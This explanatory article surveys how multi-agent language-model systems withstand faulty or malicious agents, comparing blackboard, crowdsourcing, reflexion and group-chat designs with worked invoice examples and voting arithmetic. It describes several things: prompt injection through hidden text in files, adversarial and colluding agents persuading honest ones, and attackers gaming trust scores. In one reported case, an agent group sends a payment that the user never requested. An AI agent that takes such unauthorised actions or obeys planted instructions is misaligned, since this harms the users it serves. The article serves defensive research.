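# Blackboard, crowdsourcing and reflexion patterns as safeguards in multi-agent language-model systems

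## What the three patterns are and how a faulty agent does damage

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on a task together and can affect one another's work. Most current agents run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Coding tools already use such groups, with a lead agent handing out sub-tasks to several workers that complete them in parallel. Multi-agent systems are still uncommon outside coding. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies in mid-2026 for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, and found that few had deliberately connected their agents.

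Agents in a group can divide a job or check each other's work, but the connections between them also let one agent's mistake or lie reach the rest. Researchers have proposed three patterns for connecting agents as safeguards. A blackboard is a workspace that all the agents share, crowdsourcing combines answers that several agents give separately, and reflexion puts an answer through criticism and revision. In *Designing Generative Multi-Agent Systems for Collective Intelligence and Resilience*, Dao (2025) tested all three alongside an open group chat. Most of the other evidence comes from experiments on parts of these patterns.

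### Agents and the connections between them

An agent is a language model that has a role and instructions, acts over several steps and often has tools such as a web browser or a calculator. Reid and colleagues describe a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts, observes the outcome and starts again. Two agents form a multi-agent system as soon as one can affect what the other does or knows, even if they never exchange messages. For example, one agent might save a file that the other later opens.

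Topology determines which agents can read or receive which other agents' output. Researchers write it as a directed graph, G = (V, E), where V is the set of agents and E is the set of arrows between them. *MAS-Shield* (2025), a proposal for defending such systems, defines an arrow from agent i to agent j to mean that i can send messages or results to j. An error can spread from one agent only to those that can be reached by following the arrows. Corrections also travel along arrows, so removing connections to contain errors also removes chances to catch them. The graph omits other important details, such as whether an agent has seen the original task and whether its instructions allow it to object.

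### How an agent comes to be faulty

Suppose a company has a team of agents work out what it owes on an invoice. The invoice lists 12 chairs at $85, 4 desks at $310 and a delivery charge of $140, for a total of $2,400. One agent reports $2,640, and the company is about to overpay by $240.

The agent may have made a mistake, reading the desk price as $370. Or an outsider may have compromised it through its inputs, by hiding instructions in the invoice file for any AI that reads it to report $2,640. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) also describes memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants a false record that the agent retrieves during a later task. Finally, someone may have built the agent to do harm, with instructions to inflate totals by amounts too small to notice.

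The figure $2,640 looks the same whether the agent reporting it made a mistake or lied. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) separates agents that follow the agreed procedure but get things wrong from adversarial agents that ignore it, and assumes that the other agents cannot tell which is which. "Byzantine" is a distributed-computing term for a component that may fail in any way, including by lying. The two kinds of agent can be told apart only later, if at all. An agent that misread a digit may accept a correction in the next round, while a malicious one can repeat its figure, invent a reason for it, or claim complete confidence, as the adversarial agent in the paper's experiments did.

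### The simpler arrangements

A single agent has no arrows. No other agent's error can reach it, and no other agent can catch its own.

In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next in a fixed order, so four agents have three one-way links. In a star, a central agent hands out work and collects results, and the other agents do not exchange messages with each other. Four agents in a star have six one-way links, one in each direction between the centre and each worker. The centre is a natural place to check everyone's work, but Wibowo and Polyzos point out that it is also a single point of failure.

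A mesh has no central agent. Every agent communicates directly with the others, so a full mesh of n agents has n(n − 1) one-way links, or twelve for four agents. A group chat can have the same graph, because every member reads everything, but its agents take turns in one open conversation. A malicious agent in a mesh can report a figure of $2,640 to one agent and $2,400 to another, whereas in a group chat everyone reads the same words in the same order.

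### Blackboard, crowdsourcing and reflexion

The blackboard is a design older than language models in which agents post partial results for any other agent to read and build on. *Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MetaGPT, a system modelled on a software company, whose agents post status updates, code and fixes to one central store. A blackboard holds the current state of the work rather than a record of the conversation, and other agents may keep using an entry long after its author has finished. This persistence is useful but also risky, and the survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) warns that damage is much harder to undo when agents share memory than in a single-agent system.

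In crowdsourcing, several agents answer the same question separately, and an aggregator combines their answers into one. The aggregator can be a rule, such as a majority vote, or another agent. A system that takes a vote is not crowdsourcing if its agents see each other's answers first. In the design that *ResMAS* (2026) studies, agents answer alone in the first round, read their direct neighbours' answers in the next two, and then vote, so a wrong answer can spread for two rounds before the vote.

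Reflexion works on one answer at a time. An agent drafts an answer, a critic looks for faults, and the agent revises, perhaps more than once. The critic may be the drafting agent itself or a separate agent, and either may use a tool such as a code interpreter to check the work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) classifies self-criticism as single-agent work because one agent still does all the reasoning. Results for self-criticism therefore do not show what a separate critic would achieve.

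### One invoice, five ways

Take the innocent version of the fault, in which an agent reads $310 as $370.

In a chain, the first agent copies the lines from the invoice, the second adds them up and the third writes the payment order. If the first agent miscopies a line as "4 desks at $370", the second can add the lines correctly and still get a wrong total of $2,640. The third sees only that total, and the company pays it. The second and third agents never see the invoice, and giving all three a copy would at least make a check possible. Results in *MESA* (2026) fit this explanation. Average attack success reached about 35% in a customer-service task but only 7% in a debate task, where all the agents could see the question and check each other's answers against it.

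In a group chat, all three agents have the invoice, and the order in which they speak matters. If the faulty agent goes first and announces $2,640, the next agent reads that figure before doing its own calculation. It may recalculate and object, or it may agree, in which case the last agent sees two votes for $2,640. Reid and colleagues call this tendency to agree conformity bias and trace it to training that makes models agreeable to users. If the faulty agent speaks last, after two reports of $2,400, its error is much less likely to be accepted.

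On a blackboard, the faulty agent posts the desk price as $370. An agent that checks the entry against the invoice can overwrite it, and the total will be right as long as the agent that calculated it reads the board again. If no agent checks the entry, the error can reach more agents than it would in the chain. The agent that writes the payment order uses the wrong price, and so might another agent that looks up desk prices on the board a week later.

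Crowdsourcing gives the invoice to three agents that cannot see each other's work. They return $2,400, $2,400 and $2,640, and a majority vote gives $2,400 even though no agent has noticed a mistake. An aggregator that took the average would give $2,480, a figure no agent reported. A blurred scan is more dangerous, because two agents may misread the same digit and the vote would then return the wrong figure, $2,640.

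With reflexion, the agent drafts $2,640, and the critic checks the invoice, finds the correct desk price and sends the draft back for revision. This depends on the critic having the invoice. A critic that receives only the agent's working will see that 1,020 + 1,480 + 140 = 2,640 is correct addition and approve the draft. A faulty critic can also introduce an error by telling an agent that had the right total that the desks cost $370.

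### Redundancy, visibility and correction

Crowdsourcing protects against a faulty agent mainly through redundancy, meaning that other agents do the same work. A blackboard relies mainly on visibility, meaning that other agents can see the error, and reflexion relies mainly on correction, meaning that some agent has the job of fixing it. Real systems mix these protections.

Redundancy fails when several agents make the same mistake, for example because they run the same model. Using different models does not fully prevent this. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Redundancy also needs an aggregator that compares answers. Kim and colleagues tested a system whose aggregator only joined the agents' outputs, without voting or cross-checking. Its average success rate was 0.370,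 compared with 0.466 for a single agent with a matched computing budget.

Agents that can see an error may still fail to correct it. An agent may detect a mistake but ignore it because its role does not require it to object, which Wibowo and Polyzos call passive complicity. It may also believe a false reassurance. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* that a comment claiming a bug had been corrected could lead agents to accept code that was still wrong. Each agent that can see an error can also copy it, so making work visible without checking it may do more harm than keeping it hidden.

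To correct another agent's mistake, an agent needs the right information and must not be faulty itself or blind to that mistake. The correction may also come too late. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which a planner, an executor and a critic worked in sequence. A flawed plan at the first step was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents repaired only a small fraction of earlier errors.

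### Measuring the damage

Most experiments on these questions use fault injection, in which researchers deliberately add errors to an agent or its messages and observe how the system performs. In *ResMAS*, for example, each agent has a fixed probability of giving a random answer in each round. Four measures are common across these experiments.

The score without faults is the team's ordinary result on a set of tasks, such as the percentage of invoices it gets right. The performance drop is that score minus the score with faults, in percentage points, so a team that falls from 90% to 70% has a drop of 20 points. The size of a drop depends on which agent the researchers make faulty and how often it errs, so drops from different experiments are not directly comparable.

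Attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve what the attacker wanted. In the customer-service task of *MESA*, it averaged about 35% in a chain and 10% in a mesh. The rate can rise without any drop in performance. For example, an invoice team could get a perfect performance score by adding up every total correctly, while also sending the company's bank details to a stranger.

The remaining measure is cost, which researchers usually count in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write and that providers charge for. Kim and colleagues put the extra cost over a single agent at 58% for agents that report only to an aggregator, 263% for a mesh, 285% for a star and 515% for a star whose workers also talk to each other. Each round of criticism adds to the cost. In the protocol that Lee and colleagues propose, every agent scores its neighbours' answers and then revises its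 own, which takes n(1 + 2T) model calls for n agents and T rounds, or 25 calls for five agents and two rounds.

A good score without faults is weak evidence of safety, because a reviewer that approves everything gets the same result as one that checks everything when all the work they receive is correct. Huang and colleagues compared chains, groups of peers and hierarchies, in which a higher-level agent oversees the others, on four kinds of task. With OpenAI's GPT-4o model and no faults, the three averaged 67.2, 67.5 and 67.8 out of 100. The researchers then rewrote one agent's instructions so that it made errors that were hard to spot. The hierarchies fell to 60.8, the peer groups to 56.9 and the chains to 30.1. With the older GPT-3.5, the fault-free ranking was misleading. Chains came first without a fault, at 55.6 against 53.0 for hierarchies, but last with one, at 38.2 against 46.6.

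The same gap appears when the fault is a harmful request from outside. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) gave agents with identical roles a set of software-engineering tasks in a star, a chain and a mesh. All three arrangements scored between 54% and 56% on ordinary tasks. When the requests were harmful, the refusal rate at the planning stage fell to 8.1% in the chain. This is probably because the chain's agents worked in the usual engineering order of design, code, review and test, so a harmful request looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents.

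## The MIT experiment that compared the three patterns with group chat

Only one study has compared group chat with all three proposed safeguards. It is Dao's master's thesis in engineering and management, submitted to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in May 2025. The thesis concerns systems that include agents from outside an organisation's trusted boundaries. Some of these agents may be malicious and supply wrong or harmful information to spoil the group's decisions or make the whole system fail.

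Dao tested how the number of agents, their prompts and the way they collaborated affected resilience to malicious agents. Group chat was highly vulnerable, while reflexion, crowdsourcing and the blackboard all offered some protection. Larger groups were more accurate and more resilient but used more tokens. Step-back prompting, in which an agent works out the general principle behind a question before answering it, raised accuracy and made agents less likely to produce falsehoods under a malicious agent's influence.

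### What one thesis can support

The thesis abstract gives the direction of these results but no scores or token counts. It does not name the models, describe the tasks or give the number of malicious agents. It also doesn't explain how Dao built the four arrangements, which matters because each can be built in several ways. In a reflexion system, for example, a critic checks the agent that drafts the answer, but there may be no agent checking the critic. A crowdsourcing system can survive a malicious voter more easily than a malicious aggregator. If the malicious agent had a powerful position in one arrangement and a weak one in another, the comparison would partly reflect those positions.

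The blackboard result is the most surprising, because other agents can read a malicious agent's entries on a blackboard just as they can read its messages in a group chat, so one might expect both to fail in the same way. Short entries about the work may be less persuasive than arguments in a conversation, or the agents on this blackboard may have checked entries before using them. The abstract does not give enough detail to tell.

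A single experiment can show that group chat did worse than three alternatives in the versions one researcher built. It is weak evidence that a different blackboard or critic would protect a different system. The abstract also does not rank the three alternatives against each other. The finding about group chat is easier to assess because other researchers have studied how stubborn or persuasive agents affect an open discussion.

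### How one stubborn agent can win an argument

Suppose five agents discuss the invoice from the previous section. Four honest agents have the correct total of $2,400, and a stubborn fifth insists on $2,640. Each agent's view is a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is full confidence in the correct total and 0 is full confidence in the wrong one. The honest agents start at 1, and the stubborn agent stays at 0. In each round, every honest agent reads all five scores and adopts their average.

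After one round, each honest agent holds (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 0.80. The next average is (4 × 0.80 + 0) / 5 = 0.64, and the two after that are 0.51 and 0.41. After the fourth round, all five agents lean towards $2,640. A vote before the discussion would have given the right total by four to one.

This is only an illustration, since language models do not literally average their opinions. It shows how a group can abandon a correct answer without any new evidence. The stubborn agent gave its whole argument in the first round, but the others count its opinion again in every later round, whereas a vote on separate answers would count it once.

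Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, studied a more general version of this process. They borrowed an equation that the social scientists Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen developed to describe how people in a group change their opinions:

b_i(t+1) = γ_i s_i + (1 − γ_i) [α_i b_i(t) + (1 − α_i) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t)]

Here b_i(t) is agent i's view after round t, and s_i is the view it held before the discussion. The number γ_i sets how firmly the agent holds that original view, α_i sets how slowly it moves away from its current one, and w_ij is the share of its attention it gives to agent j. For the honest agents in the invoice example, γ is 0, α is 0.2 and each w is 1/4.

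If the other agents give no weight to their original views, one agent that never changes its view will eventually convert every agent connected to it. Adding honest agents only delays this. In the invoice example, a group of ten with one stubborn member would reach the wrong answer in seven rounds instead of four.

The outcome changes if each honest agent gives even a fifth of the weight to its original view. In a group of five, honest confidence then settles at 0.56 and the majority stays right. In a group of ten, it settles at 0.71. This is one possible explanation for Dao's finding that larger groups were more resilient, but it holds only if the agents keep giving some weight to their original views.

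### Testing the illustration on language models

Abedini and colleagues then ran discussions among real language-model agents. Six agents, one of them an attacker, each answered a multiple-choice question alone and then exchanged messages for ten rounds. The attacker was instructed to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer and rebut the other agents. After each round, every agent reported how likely each option was to be correct. The questions came from two sets of 100, one on common sense and one on choosing the right software tool for a job. The researchers repeated the experiment with six models.

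The equation fitted the agents' reported opinions well, accounting for 85% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model and the question set. When the researchers fitted it only to the rounds up to the seventh, it still accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three. Earlier work cited in the paper found that plain averaging did not match how language-model agents form opinions, and the attack results also suggest this. If six agents had simply averaged their opinions, all the honest ones would have favoured the attacker's answer by the fourth round. But in the experiment, when every agent could read all the others, 33% of the honest agents' answers went from right to wrong by the tenth round, counting only questions they had all answered correctly without an attacker.

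The attacker's position also made a large difference. In a star, 65% of honest agents' answers went from right to wrong when the attacker was at the centre, compared with 24% when it was an outer agent. Open discussion was therefore far from the worst arrangement in this experiment, and passing everything through a hub is safer only if the agent at the hub is honest.

Some models were also much easier to sway than others. In one set of tests, the researchers made the attacker highly stubborn and persuasive and the honest agents moderately so. Averaged over the three arrangements, the attack succeeded 49% of the time against Ministral 3 14B, the smallest model they used, and 9% of the time against GPT-OSS-120B.

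Trust scores can help agents discount a bad source, but an attacker can exploit them. Abedini and colleagues gave the agents ten warm-up questions with known answers and attached a trust score to each agent's later messages. For GPT-5 mini, this cut the attack's success rate from 19% to 2%. An attacker that answered the warm-up questions correctly and then lied succeeded 83% of the time, because its trust score led the other agents to believe it. Updating the scores on a random fifth of the later questions lowered the rate to 35%, still higher than with no trust scores.

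### Voting before and after the discussion

An older experiment allows a direct comparison of the two votes in the invoice example. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) had three copies of the same model debate multiple-choice questions. One copy, the adversary, was told to persuade the others of a wrong answer. All three first answered alone, then read each other's answers and revised their own twice. A majority vote decided the result.

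The paper reports that the adversary lowered the group's accuracy by between 10% and almost 40%. Part of that loss comes from the adversary's own vote, which is a third of the total in a group of three, rather than from persuasion. The researchers recorded the vote at each stage, which shows the effect of the discussion separately. The table gives the percentage of questions that the majority got right with the adversary present, based on the agents' separate answers before the discussion and their answers after it.

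| Model | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Medicine (MedMCQA) | Law (Scalr) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.4 → 60.0 | 81.0 → 75.0 | 70.5 → 64.9 | 58.1 → 66.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 47.2 → 21.6 | 55.6 → 26.0 | 43.2 → 23.2 | 43.6 → 21.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.0 → 24.8 | 44.2 → 18.8 | 34.2 → 11.0 | 33.4 → 19.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 41.6 → 32.4 | 59.0 → 35.8 | 28.6 → 16.8 | 33.0 → 23.6 |
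| Yi 1.5 9B | 47.8 → 31.2 | 55.0 → 46.4 | 29.6 → 20.6 | 43.0 → 32.4 |

For the four weaker models, discussion made the results worse on all four sets of questions. GPT-3.5 lost more than half of its correct answers on three of them. Discussion improved GPT-4o's results on two sets, even with an adversary taking part, and worsened them on the other two.

Longer debates did not help. When Amayuelas and colleagues extended some to nine rounds, agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back. Warning the honest agents that someone might try to mislead them helped most of the models. The adversary also did more harm when its arguments were better. When it wrote several arguments and sent the one that a judging model rated most convincing, GPT-4o went from gaining 2.6 points on TruthfulQA to losing 5.

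In these debates, every agent answered alone before reading the others' answers. In an ordinary group chat, agents take turns from the start, and the speaking order can matter a good deal. Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues (2026) describe a "first mover effect" in their agents' discussions in *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*. Collecting answers in advance is a simple precaution, and a study of a different kind of task supports it. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined how agents generate ideas and found that groups whose members wrote down their ideas before talking started with a much wider range of ideas than groups that went straight into open discussion. No agent in that comparison was trying to mislead the others, so the result is evidence about anchoring rather than sabotage.

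### Newer models resist wrong answers better than wrong actions

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup much more favourable to attackers, in which three malicious agents in a group of five all argued for the same wrong answer. The agents answered questions using documents, held one round of discussion and reported to an orchestrator, a separate agent that made the final decision.

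Under the averaging model, the two honest agents would have dropped from 1 to 0.4 in that round and switched answers. With GPT-4o, only 3.26% of the honest agents who started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. The group's final answer changed more often, going from right to wrong on 28.3% of the questions that the group answered correctly without an attack.

One of the recorded discussions suggests how an attack can succeed without convincing any honest agent of the wrong answer. Asked which film ranked first in worldwide box-office takings, both honest agents began with the correct answer, *Avatar*. After reading three reports in favour of *Avengers: Endgame*, they searched their documents again and reported that the evidence was inconclusive. The orchestrator now had three confident reports and two uncertain ones, and it chose the majority's answer. In another case, where three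 agents had fabricated documents about a Nobel Prize, the orchestrator considered the quality of the sources and correctly chose the minority's answer.

Few honest agents gave way here compared with the discussions that Abedini and colleagues ran. Access to documents may explain the difference, since agents in those discussions had to rely on their own judgement about plausible alternatives. The same explanation fits the low success of attacks in *MESA*'s debate task, where every agent could see the question. The type of attacker matters too. Osimi and Khoriaty studied AI teams that write software and found that basic saboteurs had minimal impact on well-designed teams.

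The attack also succeeds less often against better models. When Liu and colleagues repeated it with three colluding agents, it changed 6.9% of the correct answers with GPT-5 and 3.28% with GPT-6 Astra. Dao submitted the thesis before OpenAI released either model, so its group-chat result may overstate how easily a malicious agent can now talk a group into a wrong answer.

In one test of unauthorised actions, a user asked Liu and colleagues' GPT-4o system only to update an address. The researchers had added text to the address file telling agents to read a bill, and the bill contained a request for payment. A single agent read the bill, updated the address and stopped. In a group of five agents, none of them malicious, two initially recommended paying and three did not. After one round of discussion, the two had convinced the other three, and the orchestrator sent the money.

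Text hidden in files did more damage to the group than to a single agent in 11 of 12 comparisons on office, travel and banking tasks. When three malicious agents wanted a wrong answer, unauthorised reading or writing occurred on 49% of tasks. The figure was 100% when they asked for an unauthorised read and 96% when they asked for an unauthorised write. One likely reason is that the honest agents could check an answer against the question, but had no list of permitted actions to check a proposal against.

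### The price of a larger group

Other experiments partly support Dao's finding on group size. Abedini and colleagues increased their groups from four agents to eight, keeping a single attacker, and the attack generally became less successful. The benefit was smallest when the attacker sat at the centre of a star network. Amayuelas and colleagues tried groups of two to six and found that accuracy rose with size because larger groups started out more accurate. The adversary still persuaded their members, and accuracy fell from round to round by about as much as in smaller groups.

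In both cases there was always one attacker, so a larger group also had a smaller proportion of malicious agents. An organisation that opens its system to more outside agents may not get that benefit, since some of them could be malicious too.

The added computation depends on which agents read which messages. If every agent reads every other agent's message, a group of five reads 20 messages in each round and a group of ten reads 90. In crowdsourcing, the agents answer separately and an aggregator reads the results, so doubling the group only doubles the number of answers. Enlarging a crowdsourcing system therefore adds less computation than enlarging an open discussion. A malicious agent also can't persuade the other voters, because they don't read its answer.

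### Why stepping back could help

Step-back prompting has an agent work out the general principle behind a question before it considers a specific answer. Asked for the pressure loss in a water pipe, the agent would first identify which law governs the flow and how that law accounts for friction. It could then compare another agent's suggestion with a principle it had reached by itself. In terms of the equation above, it would have a firmer original view to hold on to.

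Wiesmeier and colleagues used this same pipe problem but did not test step-back prompting. A leader agent had to find the answer with help from an advisor agent that was instructed to mislead it. The correct friction factor for the pipe is 64 divided by the Reynolds number, a standard measure of how smoothly a fluid flows. The advisor claimed it was 25 divided by that number, which changes the answer from the correct 0.32 pascals to 0.125. Both agents ran on GPT-4o mini.

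The leader's instructions strongly affected the result. The leader rejected the false formula in 47% of runs when it was warned about misleading advice and asked to keep its responses concise. Without the warning, it never did. A stronger warning, that the advisor's suggestions had been wrong in the past, raised the figure to 63%. Dropping the request for concise responses helped most, bringing it to as much as 87%. The researchers suspect that a leader allowed longer responses is more likely to solve the problem itself first, and so notice that the advisor's formula is different.

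That explanation would also account for Dao's result, but it is a guess in both cases. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) offers some indirect support. It compared three ways of prompting the agents in a group and found that asking them to reason step by step gave the highest accuracy and the fewest unsupported claims. However, a separate defence against the spread of such claims was running throughout, and reasoning step by step does not necessarily involve looking for a general principle.

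The technique cannot fix some faults. For example, an agent that can total an invoice will still get the wrong total if the only desk price it has is wrong.

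## How many faulty agents a majority vote can outweigh

In crowdsourcing, agents answer separately. As long as they can't communicate with each other, a malicious agent can't talk the honest ones out of a correct answer. It can still submit a wrong answer, and the damage depends on how the aggregator combines the answers.

The simplest aggregator counts votes and returns the most common answer. Every agent has the same influence, however confident or eloquent its answer is. Counting works only when answers can match exactly, as with invoice totals and multiple-choice options.

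Another kind of aggregator weights each vote by the agent's confidence or past record. If there are two possible answers and the agents err independently, the ideal weight for an agent that is right with probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). An agent that is right 90% of the time should count about 1.6 times as much as one that is right 80% of the time. The formula gives infinite weight to an agent that is never wrong, so a malicious agent that could set its own p to 1 would decide every vote.

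Reports and recommendations rarely match word for word, so systems that produce them often have another agent read all the answers and write a synthesis. This agent can identify a minority answer with better evidence, but it can also adopt a persuasive wrong answer, which brings back some of the risk of a group chat.

### The arithmetic of seven votes

Suppose n agents vote and f of them are faulty. Each honest agent is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the faulty agents all back the same wrong answer. For the right answer to win a majority, at least m honest agents must choose it, where m is the smallest whole number above n/2. The probability of this is

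P = Σ C(n − f, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − f − k), summed from k = m to k = n − f

where C(n − f, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the honest agents. With no faulty agents, this is the formula behind the Condorcet jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. As *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) states the theorem, if each voter is right more than half the time and votes independently, the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as voters are added.

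If one of seven agents is faulty and each honest agent is right 80% of the time, at least four of the six honest agents must be right for the majority to be right. The probability is 0.246 for exactly four, 0.393 for five and 0.262 for six, which adds up to 0.901. The table also shows what happens when honest agents share their errors half the time, and how often a single agent picked at random would be right.

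| Faulty agents out of seven | Correct majority, independent errors | Correct majority, errors shared half the time | One agent picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.967 | 0.883 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.901 | 0.851 | 0.686 |
| 2 | 0.737 | 0.769 | 0.571 |
| 3 | 0.410 | 0.605 | 0.457 |

If agents make errors independently, the first faulty agent lowers the vote's accuracy by about 7 percentage points, the second by another 16 and the third by another 33. With three faulty agents, the vote is less accurate than an agent picked at random, because the other four must all be right.

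Adding honest agents helps. With three faulty agents among 15, the majority is correct with probability 0.927. In a very large group, the right answer wins if honest agents' correct votes make up more than half of the total. If honest agents are 80% accurate, this requires fewer than 37.5% of all agents to be faulty. At 95% accuracy, the limit rises to about 47%.

The margin of a vote matters too. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority with a lead of d votes is right as 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^d), if all the voters are honest and independent and each is right with probability p. In its example of 14 advisers that are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote splits eight to six. For seven agents with 80% accuracy, a vote of four to three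 is right 80% of the time, no better than asking one of them. A system could send such narrow votes to a person.

### Faulty agents that vote together

These figures assume that the faulty agents agree on a wrong answer. If three faulty agents gave three different invoice totals, and the honest agents' mistakes also differed, two correct votes would be enough to make the right total the most common answer. The right total would then win with probability 0.973, compared with 0.410 when the faulty agents vote together.

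Agents can collude without reading each other's answers. One attacker can give all of them the same target in advance, or hide the same instruction in a document they all read. If anyone can add agents to the system, an attacker can add enough to win the vote.

*GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested collusion in discussions where two of five agents were attackers. In one strategy, the attackers endorsed each other's claims and criticised anyone who disagreed, which misled the group in 46% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Attackers that injected misinformation without coordinating succeeded in 32% to 47% of cases.

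Tao and colleagues propose a defence that starts with an auditor agent recording which agents support or question each other. The defence then gives suspicious agents test questions designed to expose them, and blocks outgoing messages from any that fail. It identified colluding agents with up to 88% accuracy. In crowdsourcing, the auditor would have no conversation to analyse, though test questions could still work.

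### Why seven copies are not seven opinions

Honest agents can also make the same mistake and so vote together. Suppose that half the time the honest agents all give the same answer, which is right with probability 0.8, and the other half of the time they err independently. With one faulty agent, the probability of a correct majority falls from 0.901 to 0.5 × 0.800 + 0.5 × 0.901 = 0.851.

Adding agents can't remove this kind of error. In the example, all the honest agents are wrong together 10% of the time, however many there are. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as a group grows, its error rate approaches the probability that some shared cause makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right.

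When two or three agents are faulty, the vote is right more often if the honest agents tend to make the same errors, because nearly all of them must be right at once for the majority to be right. The gain is limited, since honest agents that were always right or wrong together would be right 80% of the time, the same as one agent.

A common way to express the loss is the effective number of votes:

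n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two agents' errors. It is 0.5 in the example, so seven honest agents are worth about 1.75 independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.1 limits a group of any size to the equivalent of ten independent voters.

Copies of one model are likely to be highly correlated because they share the same training and gaps in knowledge. Different random seeds or prompts can vary their answers without removing a mistake that the model makes consistently. Using different models helps less than one might expect from their number. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people.

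The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% in Kohli's simulation of independent voters with the same error patterns. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, though fewer than one such question would be expected if they were independent. Even their unanimous answers were right only 90.9% of the time.

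Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But differences in the questions' difficulty, measured by that disagreement, explained only about 7% of the gap between the real and simulated votes. Weighting the models by accuracy, or using a standard method for estimating voters' error rates, closed at most 11% of the gap.

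*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the earlier finding that two wrong models often give the same wrong answer. They did so 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where chance would give 33%, and 42% of the time on another, where chance would give 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, which suggests that better models may not make better voting panels.

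In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but counting votes could not identify which one. A malicious voter can exploit these shared errors by voting for the wrong answer that honest models already tend to choose.

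Voting among copies can still help if they receive different information. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* used three classifiers built on the same model to identify members of the public speaking at council meetings. The classifiers received different inputs and made somewhat different mistakes. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any of them alone. For the invoice, this might mean giving one agent the scan, another the purchase order and a third the delivery note.

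### The one-third limit and what it assumes

In distributed computing, a group can guarantee agreement only if fewer than a third of its members are faulty. This limit comes from the Byzantine generals problem, which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease published in 1982.

Suppose a commander sends orders to two generals. A loyal general is told to attack, but the other general says he was told to retreat. Either the commander sent conflicting orders or the other general is lying, and the loyal general can't tell which. A third general's report would settle the matter. When messages carry no signatures to prove who wrote them, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to withstand f faulty ones, so seven agents can withstand two.

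A trusted vote counter prevents a malicious agent from telling different members different things, because each agent sends one vote to one place and everyone receives the same result. Seven agents could then withstand three faulty ones if every honest agent had the right answer. The table's figure for three faulty agents is only 0.410 because honest agents make mistakes. The classical limit concerns agreement between members that work correctly, and doesn't protect against honest agents agreeing on something false.

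Being able to check answers makes an even larger difference. An agent with the invoice can recalculate the total, whereas a general can't work out independently what the commander ordered. If an aggregator could check every answer reliably, it would need only one correct answer. With three faulty agents out of seven, the probability that at least one of the four honest agents is right is 1 − 0.2⁴ = 0.998, compared with 0.410 for a correct majority. Even with six faulty agents, the only honest one is right 80% of the time.

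The one-third limit therefore does not apply to agents when they can check the answer to a question. Their situation is closer to that of the generals when they can rely only on each other's reports, for example about what a customer said on the phone.

### Six "malicious" agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, reported that groups of seven agents could reach correct answers even when six were "malicious", though none of these agents had instructions to mislead. In the first experiments, the honest agent ran GPT-4o mini and the six "malicious" ones ran GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model. All seven had the same prompt, which told them to be helpful.

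A group succeeded if its final answer was right. The researchers used ten questions from each of several sets, chosen so that the stronger model did well and the weaker one did badly. On school maths problems, a group whose agents could all read each other's answers got nine out of ten right. But 63% of the individual answers were already correct before the agents exchanged any. Even if the honest agent never made a mistake, the six malicious agents must have been right about 57% of the time.

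Another set contained harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game. Here the malicious agents did much worse at first, and the connections between agents mattered more. The group handled eight of the ten questions correctly when every agent could read all the others' answers, but only two when the agents were connected in a chain, and one in a star with a malicious agent at the centre.

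Zheng and colleagues then designed a confidence-based aggregator. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The system then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties. One agent with 0.95 confidence therefore outweighs six with 0.90.

In one version, the agents state their own confidence. In the other, a small classifier trained on answers already marked right or wrong estimates it from the model's internal activity. The second version chose the right answer to all ten questions in both sets, in every arrangement tested, although only one in seven of the agents' answers was right at the start.

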